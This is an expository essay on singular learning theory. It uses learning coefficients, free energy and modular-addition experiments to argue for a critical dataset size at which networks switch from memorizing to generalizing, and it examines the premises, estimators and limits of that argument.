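# Memorization and generalization as competing phases: learning coefficients and the critical dataset size

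## Two ways to fit the training data, and how to score them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Networks that match the examples well can still behave differently on other inputs. Some memorize, meaning they have in effect stored the examples one at a time, and they fail on new ones. Others generalize because their weights compute the rule behind the examples.

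Which of the two solutions training produces often depends on the number of examples, n. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks, suggests a reason. It assigns each solution a measure of complexity, the learning coefficient λ. If λ grows with every example for the solution that stores the examples, but stays constant for the solution that learns the rule, then above some dataset size training should produce the rule-learning solution instead. To judge that argument, we need a task on which the two kinds of solution are easy to tell apart, and a clear idea of what λ measures.

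### Modular addition

The usual task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock add this way, with p = 12. There are only p² possible inputs, so an experimenter can list them all, train on some and test on the rest. With p = 5 there are 25 inputs. Here are seven of them, for a training set of four.

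| a | b | a + b mod 5 | In the training set? | Lookup table's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | no | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | no | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The lookup table holds the four training rows and returns 0 for everything else. Both columns are correct on the training rows. On the other 21 inputs, the rule is always right, while the lookup table is right only on the five whose answer is 0. A *memorizing solution* is a set of weights that, like the lookup table, fits the training examples one by one and fails on unseen inputs. A *generalizing solution* is a set of weights that computes the underlying rule, so it is right on both seen and unseen inputs.

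*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) encodes each pair as a list of 2p zeros and ones, with a single one marking a and another marking b. The list doesn't show that 3 comes before 4, but trained networks still learn the arithmetic. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the algorithm that researchers recovered from one small network as a "clock". Roughly, it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Since angles wrap around after a full turn, so does the sum.

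A low training error gives little indication of whether a network has memorized its training data or found a solution that generalizes. Levine notes that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels, even random ones, on n points in d dimensions.

Sometimes a single training run reaches both solutions in turn. The network fits its training data early, does badly on held-out inputs for a long stretch, and then abruptly improves on them. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. Cullen and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its ceiling almost at once, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply only much later. Grokking is a change over training time on a fixed dataset, so it differs from a change in behavior between a small dataset and a large one, even if the same two solutions are involved.

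### Why the volume of good weights matters

A Bayesian treatment gives every setting of the weights a probability density instead of picking one setting. It starts from a prior density φ(w), which says how plausible the weights w are before any data. Write L_n(w) for the training loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the n examples. The density after the data have come in, the *posterior*, is proportional to

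φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w)).

Because the weights are continuous, any single setting of them has probability zero, and only regions of weight space can have positive probability. A region has more posterior probability if it fits the data better or if it is larger. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but the region around one where the loss stays nearly as low has a thousand times the volume of the region around the other. With a flat prior, the larger region gets about a thousand times the posterior probability.

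A loss is "nearly as low" if it is within about 1/n of the best, because weights whose loss is higher by ε have a density smaller by a factor of exp(−nε). Weights with much higher loss than that hardly count. As n grows, the tolerance shrinks, and which solution is favored depends on how fast each one's volume shrinks.

The learning coefficient is the rate of that shrinking. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a minimum w* of the loss L and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε goes to zero,

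V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* at w*. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a logarithmic correction, which disappears when m = 1, and c is a constant. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying the weights takes roughly λ more bits. The learning coefficient of a whole model is the smallest local coefficient among its best solutions.

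L here is the population loss, the expected loss over everything the data source can produce. In modular addition, that means all p² pairs. A memorizing solution minimizes the training loss but has a high population loss, so the definition does not cover it as it stands.

### Three volumes worked out

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, so its weight space is a square of area 4. Let K(a, b) be the loss minus its minimum.

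In the regular case the loss is bowl-shaped, as in K = a² + b². The points with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. With d weights the disc becomes a d-dimensional ball whose volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. This is half the number of parameters, which is the classical measure of complexity.

If b instead has no effect, then K = a². The good region is a strip of width 2√ε and the full height of the square, so its area is 4√ε. There are still two weights, but λ has dropped to 1/2. Networks have many such flat directions. In Levine's example, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output.

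The third loss is K = a²b², which is zero along both axes. The condition K ≤ ε is equivalent to |ab| ≤ √ε, which defines a cross-shaped region along the axes. In one quadrant, the part with a below √ε has area √ε, and the rest has area equal to the integral of √ε/a from √ε to 1, which is √ε·log(1/√ε). The four quadrants together have area 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the leading term now includes a factor of log(1/ε), so m = 2.

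| Loss K(a, b) | Area where K ≤ ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| a² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| a²b² | 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.032 |

Counting curved directions gives the wrong λ at the center of the cross. The surface has no curvature there, so the count is zero, but λ is 1/2. λ also doesn't have to be a multiple of 1/2. It is 1/4 for a²b⁴, a case that Lau and colleagues draw. They also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates doesn't change λ. Such a change can alter the volume itself and most measures of curvature.

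A simple rule can have a higher λ than a lookup table. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight, w, and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. λ is 1/16 near w = 0, where the model is the lookup table, and 1/2 near w = 1, where it is the simple function. They admit the example is contrived, but it shows that λ measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to represent a function. Whether rules have a lower λ than lookup tables in real networks therefore has to be measured.

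### Free energy and phases

Fit and volume now go into one score. The posterior weight of a region around w* is roughly exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times the volume at tolerance 1/n, and by the volume law that volume is about c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the product is the region's *free energy*:

F_n ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a constant.

Solutions with lower free energy get more posterior weight. Watanabe proved the expansion under technical conditions on the model and the data. The first term is small when the weights fit the training data, and the second is small when good weights are plentiful. At n = 1,000, log n is about 6.9, so if one solution's λ is lower by 10, its second term is lower by 69, which offsets a training loss that is higher by 0.069 per example. At n = 100,000, the same difference in λ offsets only 0.00115 per example. With enough data, the solution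 that fits better gets more posterior weight, unless the two fit equally well.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) use this score to divide the space of weights into phases. A *phase* is a region whose solutions behave alike and which competes with other regions for posterior probability. A *phase transition* happens at the sample size where one phase's free energy becomes lower than another's.

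Chen and colleagues checked the idea on a very small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Its solutions look like polygons when the weights are plotted in the plane. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon fits better, with loss 0.04819, but its λ is 8.5. Equating the two free energies puts the transition at n = 601, and when they sampled the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The agreement is good for a formula that strictly holds only as n goes to infinity, but it depends on the constant term, which they approximated from the prior. Without that term, the equation gives about 445.

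In that example, extra data favor the more complex phase because it fits better. Memorizing and generalizing solutions, by contrast, both bring the training loss close to zero, so the first term nearly cancels and the comparison depends on λ·log n and the smaller terms. If λ were fixed for both solutions, the comparison would favor the one with the lower λ at every reasonably large n. For the leading terms to produce a crossover, the memorizing solution's λ has to change with n.

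This analysis concerns the posterior, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior does, and they suggest that distance or a high barrier between the two could prevent it. Cullen and colleagues warn against treating sample size as training time. In their account, λ indicates which solution is statistically favored, while the optimizer's dynamics determine when training moves to it. Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the posterior does.

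### Estimating λ by sampling

Computing λ exactly requires difficult algebraic geometry, and nobody can do it for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate it by perturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. The rise is small when many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss.

The procedure starts at the trained weights w*. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, moves the weights a little downhill, pulls them slightly back toward w*, and adds random noise. The name for this is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Run for long enough with small enough steps, it should visit weights with a density proportional to

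exp(−n·β·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where γ sets the strength of the pull and β is an inverse temperature, by default 1/log n. A smaller β lets the weights wander further uphill. The estimate is the average rise in training loss, scaled up:

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

The volume law explains the scaling. With m = 1, the density of weight space at height K above the minimum is proportional to K^(λ−1), and the sampler weights it by exp(−nβK). The mean height is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ = n/log n gives λ. For the bowl K = w², the samples are Gaussian, the mean height is 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, the correct value of λ.

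Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. The estimates followed the exact formula for these networks, at sizes up to 100 million weights. On the polygons, Chen and colleagues estimated 7.7 for the pentagon, whose true value is 7, and 9.0 for the hexagon, whose true value is 8.5. They estimated 9.9 for a variant of the pentagon whose true value is also 8.5. Errors of that size would not hide a large gap between two solutions, but they could reverse the order of two solutions with similar values.

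The temperature is one source of trouble. With β = 1/log n, the factor nβ = n/log n grows with the dataset, so the steps must shrink to stay stable, and the gradient then overwhelms the noise that the sampler needs to explore. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) therefore replaces n/log n with m/log m, where m is the batch size. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) sets the factor to 30. Such choices can change the estimate of λ, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) studies this effect. The sampler explores rises in loss of about λ/(nβ), so changing the factor changes the scale at which it measures the valley, and real valleys need not follow one power law at every scale. When λ is compared across dataset sizes, it therefore matters whether the factor changed along with n.

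Lau and colleagues found step size to be the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler stops before it has spread out, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the run becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. The early samples also have to be discarded because the loss is still climbing. If the loss is still rising at the end of the run, even slowly, the estimate can be seriously low.

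The sampler is not guaranteed to converge. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the known convergence proofs limit how fast the gradient may grow, and that even deep linear networks break this limit. The paper also tests the sampler more strictly, comparing its estimates with exact values of λ at individual solutions, whereas the earlier comparison used the minimum over all solutions. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, where λ is smallest. In a small language model, it could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning. A version that adapts the step size for each weight did better, and when it was badly tuned, its failures were easy to notice.

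Finally, w* may not be a minimum. At a saddle point, the loss decreases in some directions, so the volume of weights at or below the current loss does not shrink to zero and λ is undefined. In practice, the sampler moves to lower loss and the estimate can turn negative. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded any run in which more than 5% of the samples lay below the starting loss. A stronger pull toward w* also helps, but if it is too strong it outweighs the gradient, and the estimate then depends more on γ than on the network. Grokking experiments are prone to this problem. Weights from the middle of a run are still changing, and many runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so even the final weights minimize the loss plus the penalty rather than the loss used in the estimate.

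## The argument for a critical dataset size

If a memorizing solution's learning coefficient grows with the dataset while a generalizing solution's stays fixed, the two should have equal free energy at some dataset size, called the *crossover size*, n*.

The argument needs four premises.

1. Both solutions fit the training data equally well.
2. The generalizing solution has a learning coefficient λ_gen that does not depend on n.
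3. The memorizing solution has a learning coefficient of about c·n, where c is the amount that each stored example adds.
4. The remaining terms in the two free energies are equal.

Now subtract one free energy from the other. The loss terms cancel because the fits are equal, and the remaining terms cancel by assumption, which leaves

F_mem − F_gen = (c·n − λ_gen)·log n.

The generalizing solution has the lower free energy when this is positive. Since log n is positive for every n above 1, the sign depends only on the bracket, and the crossover is at

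n* = λ_gen / c.

This is the complexity of the rule, which is fixed, divided by the complexity added by storing one example. The logarithm doesn't affect where the crossover falls, but it makes the change abrupt. With c = 1, each extra example near n* multiplies the posterior odds in favor of the rule by roughly n. If n* is a few hundred, having ten examples more or fewer than n* makes one solution overwhelmingly more probable than the other.

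No single work appears to state the whole argument. Chen and colleagues supply the free-energy comparison and define a critical sample size, for phases whose coefficients are fixed. Cullen and colleagues apply the comparison to memorizing and generalizing solutions. They write the gap as (λ_a − λ_b)·log n and note that the competition can produce a sharp switch at a critical sample size, but their coefficients don't change with n either. The learning coefficients used here come from a hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*. Dmitry Vaintrob's informal essay *The generalization phase diagram* comes closest to the complete argument, but it is framed in terms of circuit efficiency and gives no formula for n*. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) make a parallel argument for a critical dataset size in *Explaining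 grokking through circuit efficiency*, using the size of the weights in place of λ. The formula above combines these pieces, and none of these authors claims the numbers it gives.

### Reasons for the premises

The argument assumes equal fit because a network with enough weights can bring the training loss close to zero by either memorizing or generalizing. The fits don't have to match exactly. With c = 1 and λ_gen = 452, the values used below for p = 113, a memorizing loss higher by 0.1 per example would bring the crossover only about seven examples sooner, because each stored example already adds log n, or about 6, to the free energy.

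The generalizing coefficient should stay fixed as examples are added, because weights that already predict a new example don't need to change. But it should depend on p, because the network receives each number as a separate symbol and has to learn a position on the circle for each. Panickssery and Vaintrob put the smallest effective dimension of a solution at 4p for their architecture. They left the derivation to a later post, but a simple count gives the same number: two coordinates for each of the p input symbols and two for each of the p possible answers. In their trained networks, the estimates grew with p at close to twice that rate, 8p.

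The learning coefficient of a generalizing solution can grow with the network's width as well as with p. For a two-layer network with K hidden neurons that square their inputs, Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution. In one experiment they used p = 53 and K = 1,024, for which the formula gives 80,896, but there are only 2,809 possible inputs. If memorizing each example adds one to the coefficient, no dataset would be large enough to favor the generalizing solution, yet those networks did generalize. Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value and note that a trained solution that effectively uses fewer distinct neurons would have a proportionally lower coefficient. The 4p figure is best read as the lowest coefficient among the generalizing solutions a network could find, and the solution it does find may have a much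 higher one.

The case for a memorizing coefficient that grows with n is partly folklore, as its proponents say. In their published dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry Vaintrob suggest that storing one example takes effectively one weight, so each stored example has an effective dimension of about one. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates for networks trained on random tables, which have no rule to find, were also close to one unit per training example. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that 2n + d weights are enough for a two-layer network to fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. A regular model with that many weights would have λ = n + d/2, which again grows by one unit per example. All of this assumes that a learning coefficient can depend on the training set, although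 its definition uses the population loss.

"One unit" can mean two things here because Panickssery and Vaintrob write the volume law with the exponent d/2 and call d the learning coefficient. Their d corresponds to 2λ in the free-energy formula. The factor of two cancels in λ_gen/c if both quantities use the same convention, but not if someone divides a count of dimensions by an estimate of λ.

### Terms the formula leaves out

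The assumption that the remaining terms are equal has the least support. Chen and colleagues combine all terms of order log log n or smaller with the prior volume of the phase into one number per phase, which they treat as constant. They could approximate this number for the polygons, where leaving it out would have moved the predicted transition by about a quarter. Nobody seems to have computed it for modular addition.

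Suppose the omitted terms are larger for the memorizing solution by k. The crossover then satisfies (c·n − λ_gen)·log n + k = 0, which gives

n* ≈ λ_gen/c − k/(c·log n*).

With λ_gen = 452 and c = 1, a difference of k = 100 lowers n* by about 16 examples. Some contributions to k are much smaller. The clock algorithm can run at any of (p − 1)/2 speeds, which gives 56 versions of the rule for p = 113. Because posterior weight can be spread over all 56, the rule's free energy is lower by log 56, or about 4, which moves n* by less than one example. Multiplicities also have little effect. At n = 452, log log n is 1.8, so a difference of 10 in m between the two solutions would move n* by only about three examples.

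A fixed difference between the constants therefore has a fairly small effect, but the difference may depend on n. In a regular model, every weight adds a term to the constant in the free energy, so if storing each example takes its own weight, the memorizing solution's constant grows with n too. Adding 1 to that constant per stored example would lower the crossover from 452 to about 387, and subtracting 1 per example would raise it to about 537. The effect cancels only if the constant is proportional to λ, with the same factor for both solutions. The formula can give the order of magnitude of n*, but a 20% disagreement with an experiment would be only weak evidence against the idea.

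### A bucket of circuits

Vaintrob reaches the same crossover without using free energies. He treats a network as a collection of circuits, each of which does one job. A circuit's complexity is the resources needed to build it, and its importance is how much it reduces the error. Vaintrob's example is a program that conjugates French verbs. The routine for regular verbs applies to many verbs, while the entry for an irregular verb applies to one. If memory is short, a programmer keeps the routine and drops the exceptions. A circuit's efficiency is the ratio of its importance to its complexity, and when total complexity is limited, the most efficient circuits should be included first.

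A network can always use a circuit that memorizes a single training example. This circuit has constant complexity and corrects one of the n examples, so its efficiency is about 1/n. Memorization is therefore favored over any less efficient rule. Vaintrob calls this the "infrared catastrophe", by analogy with physical systems in which low-energy phenomena collapse into noise.

The essay illustrates the argument with the artificial task of deciding whether a ten-letter string begins with one of a list of special prefixes, some short and some long. Suppose the alphabet has 100 letters and the training set has a million strings. A given two-letter prefix then begins about 100 of the training strings, so learning it is much better than storing those strings separately. A three-letter prefix begins about one, so learning the prefix is no better than storing the string. A four-letter prefix probably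 doesn't occur at all. All the prefixes are equally part of the task, but the longer ones aren't worth learning at this dataset size.

In modular addition, a circuit that implements the rule has complexity of order p and helps on every input, so its efficiency is of order 1/p regardless of the number of training examples, n. The efficiency of storing examples is 1/n, which falls as the dataset grows. The two efficiencies are equal when n is of order p. For example, if the rule has complexity 4p and each stored example has complexity 1, they are equal at n = 4p. If the training set contains all p² inputs, the rule is more efficient by a factor of order p.

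The picture also suggests why memorization usually comes first in training, even on datasets where the rule is eventually favored. A memorizing circuit is inefficient but tiny. According to Kaarel and Vaintrob, training has to find only about one weight to switch such a circuit on, whereas a rule circuit reduces the loss very little until many weights are in place. Size therefore has more influence than efficiency on which circuits appear early, although efficiency determines which ones are worth keeping.

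Vaintrob calls this account a cartoon. It ignores constant factors and logarithms, as well as the way circuits in real networks overlap and depend on each other. The cartoon also allows a network to combine some stored examples with part of the rule, but the comparison of two pure phases leaves out such mixtures.

### The prediction for p = 113

Addition modulo p = 113 has 12,769 possible inputs. If each memorized example adds one unit of complexity, the crossover is at 452 examples (3.5% of the inputs) using the idealized complexity of 4p for the generalizing solution, and at 904 examples (7.1%) using the fitted complexity of 8p. A positive gap in the table means the generalizing solution is favored.

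| Training examples | Share of all inputs | F_mem − F_gen if λ_gen = 452 | F_mem − F_gen if λ_gen = 904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | −1,621 | −3,703 |
| 452 | 3.5% | 0 | −2,763 |
| 904 | 7.1% | 3,077 | 0 |
| 3,831 | 30% | 27,880 | 24,150 |

The gaps are large on either side of the crossover. With 30% of the inputs used for training, the memorizing solution would need an advantage of more than 20,000 in the omitted terms to remain favored. However, both fits are extrapolated. The largest prime in Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments was 53, and one unit per example fitted well only up to tables with p = 25, or 500 training examples.

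Because n* grows in proportion to p while the number of inputs grows as p², the critical share n*/p² falls as 1/p.

| p | Possible inputs | n* = 4p | Share | n* = 8p | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 40 | more than all |
| 23 | 529 | 92 | 17.4% | 184 | 34.8% |
| 53 | 2,809 | 212 | 7.5% | 424 | 15.1% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 452 | 3.5% | 904 | 7.1% |
| 401 | 160,801 | 1,604 | 1.0% | 3,208 | 2.0% |

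For very small p, the rule may be more complex than memorization at every dataset size. With p = 5 and a rule complexity of 8p, the rule is more complex than even the full table of 25 sums. Varma and colleagues give the same warning about their own version of the argument: when there are few possible inputs, even the largest possible dataset may be smaller than the critical size.

### Counting bits

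A similar argument compares description lengths. If the inputs are given, a lookup table has to record one of p answers for each of n examples, which takes n·log₂p bits. For p = 113, that is 6.82 bits per example, or about 3,080 bits for 452 examples and 87,000 for the full addition table. A program that computes a + b mod p has a fixed length of B bits, so it is the shorter description once n exceeds B/log₂p.

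The answer depends heavily on the language of the program. In an ordinary programming language, modular addition fits on one line. If that line takes 200 bits, the program is shorter than the table from the thirtieth example on. A network has no built-in addition and has to encode the rule in its weights. Setting them to within a tolerance of 1/n takes about λ_gen·log₂n bits, because each halving of the tolerance costs λ_gen bits. The crossover then satisfies

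n·log p = λ_gen·log n.

For p = 113, the solution is n = 614 (4.8% of the inputs) if λ_gen is 4p, and n = 1,383 (10.8%) if it is 8p. The factor of two in the definition of λ no longer cancels here, so if 4p counts dimensions, λ_gen is 2p and the crossover drops to 267. The earlier figures fall within this range, and the new ones still grow roughly in proportion to p. The two versions agree when c·log n = log p, which means that storing an example in the weights takes as many bits as writing down its answer.

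A third candidate is a network that has learned nothing and gives every answer a probability of 1/p. Its total training loss is n·log p, exactly the length of the lookup table, so by this measure memorizing is no better than learning nothing. In the free-energy version with c = 1, each memorized example adds log n to the free energy, which exceeds log p once n exceeds p. If the network that has learned nothing has a small coefficient of its own, it should have lower free energy than the memorizing one from 113 examples onward, well before the network that has learned the rule is favored. With c = 1/2 this problem disappears, because half of log n stays below log p until the training set contains all p² inputs. This is some reason to read "one unit per example" as one dimension, or λ = 1/2, although the omitted terms could also change the result.

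*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, by DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, tracks the complexity of networks during training, using a measure based on lossy compression that is close to description length. Complexity rose as the networks memorized. It fell again as the regularized network began to generalize, while the unregularized network stayed complex and never generalized. This supports the claim that the memorizing solution is more complex than the generalizing one on a fixed dataset, but it does not show how the complexity of memorizing grows as examples are added, which the crossover depends on.

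### Consequences to test

If the argument is right, the critical number of examples should double when p doubles, and the critical share of the inputs should halve. Alternatively, a network might need a fixed share of the inputs, in which case doubling p would quadruple the number of examples. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, mentions earlier work that describes the threshold as a critical ratio instead of a critical size. Measuring the threshold at several values of p can distinguish the two possibilities, but measuring it at a single p can't, because any one threshold can be expressed as either a number or a share.

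The crossover should also be independent of training time, which does not appear in λ_gen/c. Longer training may let a network reach the favored solution, but it should not change which solution is favored. If the measured threshold keeps falling as training continues, that would reflect slow learning near n*, and only the value at which it settles would test the prediction. By contrast, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* explains grokking in modular arithmetic by comparing the time a network needs to memorize with the time it needs to generalize, both of which depend on the number of parameters.

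The formula also has no term for the optimizer, which may affect which solution training finds. In Tian's analysis, a small learning rate makes the generalizing solution more likely near the critical size. Vaintrob reports the opposite from modular addition experiments with Panickssery, where networks trained with a small learning rate were more likely to end in a memorizing minimum. Whichever is right, a threshold found by gradient descent could differ from n* for reasons unrelated to λ. In some tasks, gradient descent may not find the favored solution at all. Vaintrob's example is parity learning, which has an efficient rule that gradient descent can't find in a reasonable time.

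Finally, the change should be reversible, because the posterior depends on the current dataset and not on the order in which the examples arrived. If a network has learned the rule from a large dataset and then continues training on fewer than n* examples, it should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues predicted this from circuit efficiency, observed it, and named it *ungrokking*. The observation fits the present argument, but it also fits Tian's explanation, which doesn't compare complexities. In Tian's account, the data distribution determines whether the training landscape has optima for generalizing features, memorizing features, or both, and a smaller dataset can leave only memorizing optima for the weights to move to. A failure to ungrok wouldn't refute the present argument either, because gradient descent may be unable to leave the generalizing solution even when the posterior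 favors the memorizing one.

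## What it means for a learning coefficient to depend on the data

The argument for a critical dataset size requires a memorizing solution whose learning coefficient λ grows with the number of examples n. In Watanabe's theory, λ cannot grow with n, because it depends only on the model and the distribution that produces the data, and both stay fixed as n goes to infinity. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which algorithm the posterior favors among solutions with equal loss. Under the theorem, that loss is the expected loss on new data, whereas memorizing and generalizing solutions have equal loss only on the training set.

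### What the theorem covers

Levine's statement of the theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Usually many settings do, and λ can differ between them. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest λ, and the expected error on new data falls as λ/n. The competing solutions are all correct on every input, so none of them is a memorizing solution.

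The theory does imply that memorizing solutions are eventually disfavored, but because of their loss on examples they haven't stored. For example, weights might store 100 sums modulo 113 and give every answer a probability of 1/113 on all other inputs. Each example they haven't stored then adds log 113, or 4.73, to the total loss. Over 1,000 examples drawn from all 12,769 pairs, that adds up to about 4,690, while the complexity term of a rule with λ = 452 is 452·log 1,000, or 3,122. The loss of these fixed weights grows linearly in n, so it eventually outweighs any difference in λ·log n.

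A network trained on all 1,000 examples could store all of them, with near-zero training loss. But its weights would then be different for every dataset, whereas the theorem describes fixed weights as the dataset grows. Substituting λ = c·n into λ/n gives a constant error of c, which describes memorization fairly well, but the theorem doesn't justify the substitution.

### Transitions between phases with fixed coefficients

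The polygon solutions that Chen and colleagues studied show what the theory can predict without a growing λ. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the changes in population loss, learning coefficient and constant term between one phase and another. The transition is at the n that solves

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0.

If the constants are equal and the loss falls, the equation can be solved only when λ rises, as it does from the pentagon to the hexagon. The memorization argument requires a transition in the opposite direction, toward the simpler solution.

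The constants, 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, come from the prior, which penalizes half the squared length of the weights. They also shift other transitions. Chen and colleagues predict that the transition from a type of square to the pentagon occurs at n = 380 with the constants and n = 327 without them. That prediction is hard to check because their assignment of posterior samples to polygons became increasingly uncertain below about 400 examples.

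For two solutions with equal loss and fixed coefficients, the first term vanishes and the equation becomes log n = −Δc/Δλ. If the generalizing solution's λ is lower by 10 and its constant is higher by 60, the crossover is at e⁶, or about 403 examples. If the constant is higher by 70, the crossover is at e⁷, or about 1,097. So a crossover can occur without a growing λ, but its position depends exponentially on the constant, which is the least understood part of the free energy.

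One transition with fixed coefficients resembles the critical dataset size. If λ is near zero for a network that has learned nothing, its free energy equals that of a network that has learned the rule when n·log p = λ_gen·log n, the same equation we got by counting bits. This threshold is much closer to Watanabe's setting, but it marks where learning the rule becomes better than learning nothing, and does not involve memorization.

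### Measuring λ on the training set

λ depends on the data if it is defined with the training loss instead of the population loss. Memorizing solutions then become true minima, and the volume law applies to them. Cullen and colleagues' theorem on memorizing solutions does this by treating a finite dataset as the whole data distribution. Lau and colleagues' estimator does something similar in practice. They note that it uses the training data twice, to find w* and then to measure the rise in loss, but they saw no harm from this in their experiments.

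This change weakens the connection to generalization. The theorem would now describe many draws from the same n examples, and λ/n would be the error on those examples, so a low λ would no longer imply anything about unseen inputs.

The number n also has two roles, as the number of stored examples in c·n and as the source of the tolerance 1/n that produces the factor log n. Watanabe's expansion requires the tolerance to go to zero while the data distribution stays fixed. In the actual posterior each example counts once, so if n examples constrain n directions in weight space, there is only about one observation per direction. A large-sample formula may be inaccurate with so few.

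### Measuring λ at a finite temperature

Vaintrob's essay *Memorization-generalization in practice* keeps the tolerance finite instead. A sampler visits weights with a density proportional to exp(−L(w)/t), where the temperature t sets how much extra loss is acceptable. We can define the coefficient at temperature t as the average rise in loss divided by t, which matches the usual estimator. As t increases, the sampler scrambles the least efficient circuits first. Vaintrob expects a plot of the coefficient against log t to be mostly flat in simple tasks, with a jump wherever the sampler has scrambled all the circuits of one efficiency and starts on more efficient ones.

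Changing the temperature can change the learning coefficient at a finite tolerance. A commenter objected that it only multiplies the loss by a constant, which doesn't affect λ, but that is correct only in the limit of zero tolerance. Suppose a memory weight v, between −1 and 1, raises the loss by v² until the rise reaches 0.01, where the network has forgotten the example and the loss stays flat. At t = 0.0005, the coefficient is 1/2. At t = 0.1, it can't exceed 0.1, because it is the average rise divided by t, and the average rise is at most 0.01.

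This version depends on the dataset size n. Forgetting one of the n examples raises the average loss by about (log p)/n if the network falls back on guessing. The posterior's temperature is 1/n, but the estimator's default is (log n)/n. When n exceeds p, the increase in loss is smaller than the default temperature. A sampler that moved freely would then lose the stored examples, unless the pull toward w* prevented it. Vaintrob similarly places the classical measurement "just above the memorization scale", where λ describes the least efficient circuit that is still more efficient than memorization. If so, the default temperature is a poor choice for measuring the complexity of memorization.

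At a finite temperature, λ also loses its invariance under changes of coordinates, which Lau and colleagues proved only in the limit of zero tolerance. The coefficient becomes a curve whose shape depends on the coordinates and the prior, and Watanabe's theorem no longer connects it to generalization.

### A rule plus one memory weight per example

A small model shows what the training-set version measures. Let the output on training example i be u·yᵢ + vᵢ, where yᵢ is the correct answer, u is the strength of a shared rule, and vᵢ is a memory weight used only for that example. An unseen input has no memory weight, so its output is u·y. With two training examples whose answers are 1 and 2, the squared loss is proportional to

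(u + v₁ − 1)² + (2u + v₂ − 2)².

| Solution | u | v₁ | v₂ | Training loss | Output on an unseen input whose answer is 3 | λ on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Generalizing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The exact fits form a straight line through the three-dimensional weight space. Moving along the line leaves the loss unchanged, and moving in either of the two other directions raises it quadratically, so λ is 2/2 = 1 at every point on the line. With n examples, λ is n/2 at every exact fit, so the generalizing solution is exactly as complex as the memorizing one.

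This happens because the generalizing solution requires its memory weights to be zero, and keeping a weight near 0 takes as much precision as keeping it near 2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes λ as the effective number of parameter directions that the data pin down. In this model λ is half that number, and each example pins down one more direction whichever solution the network has found.

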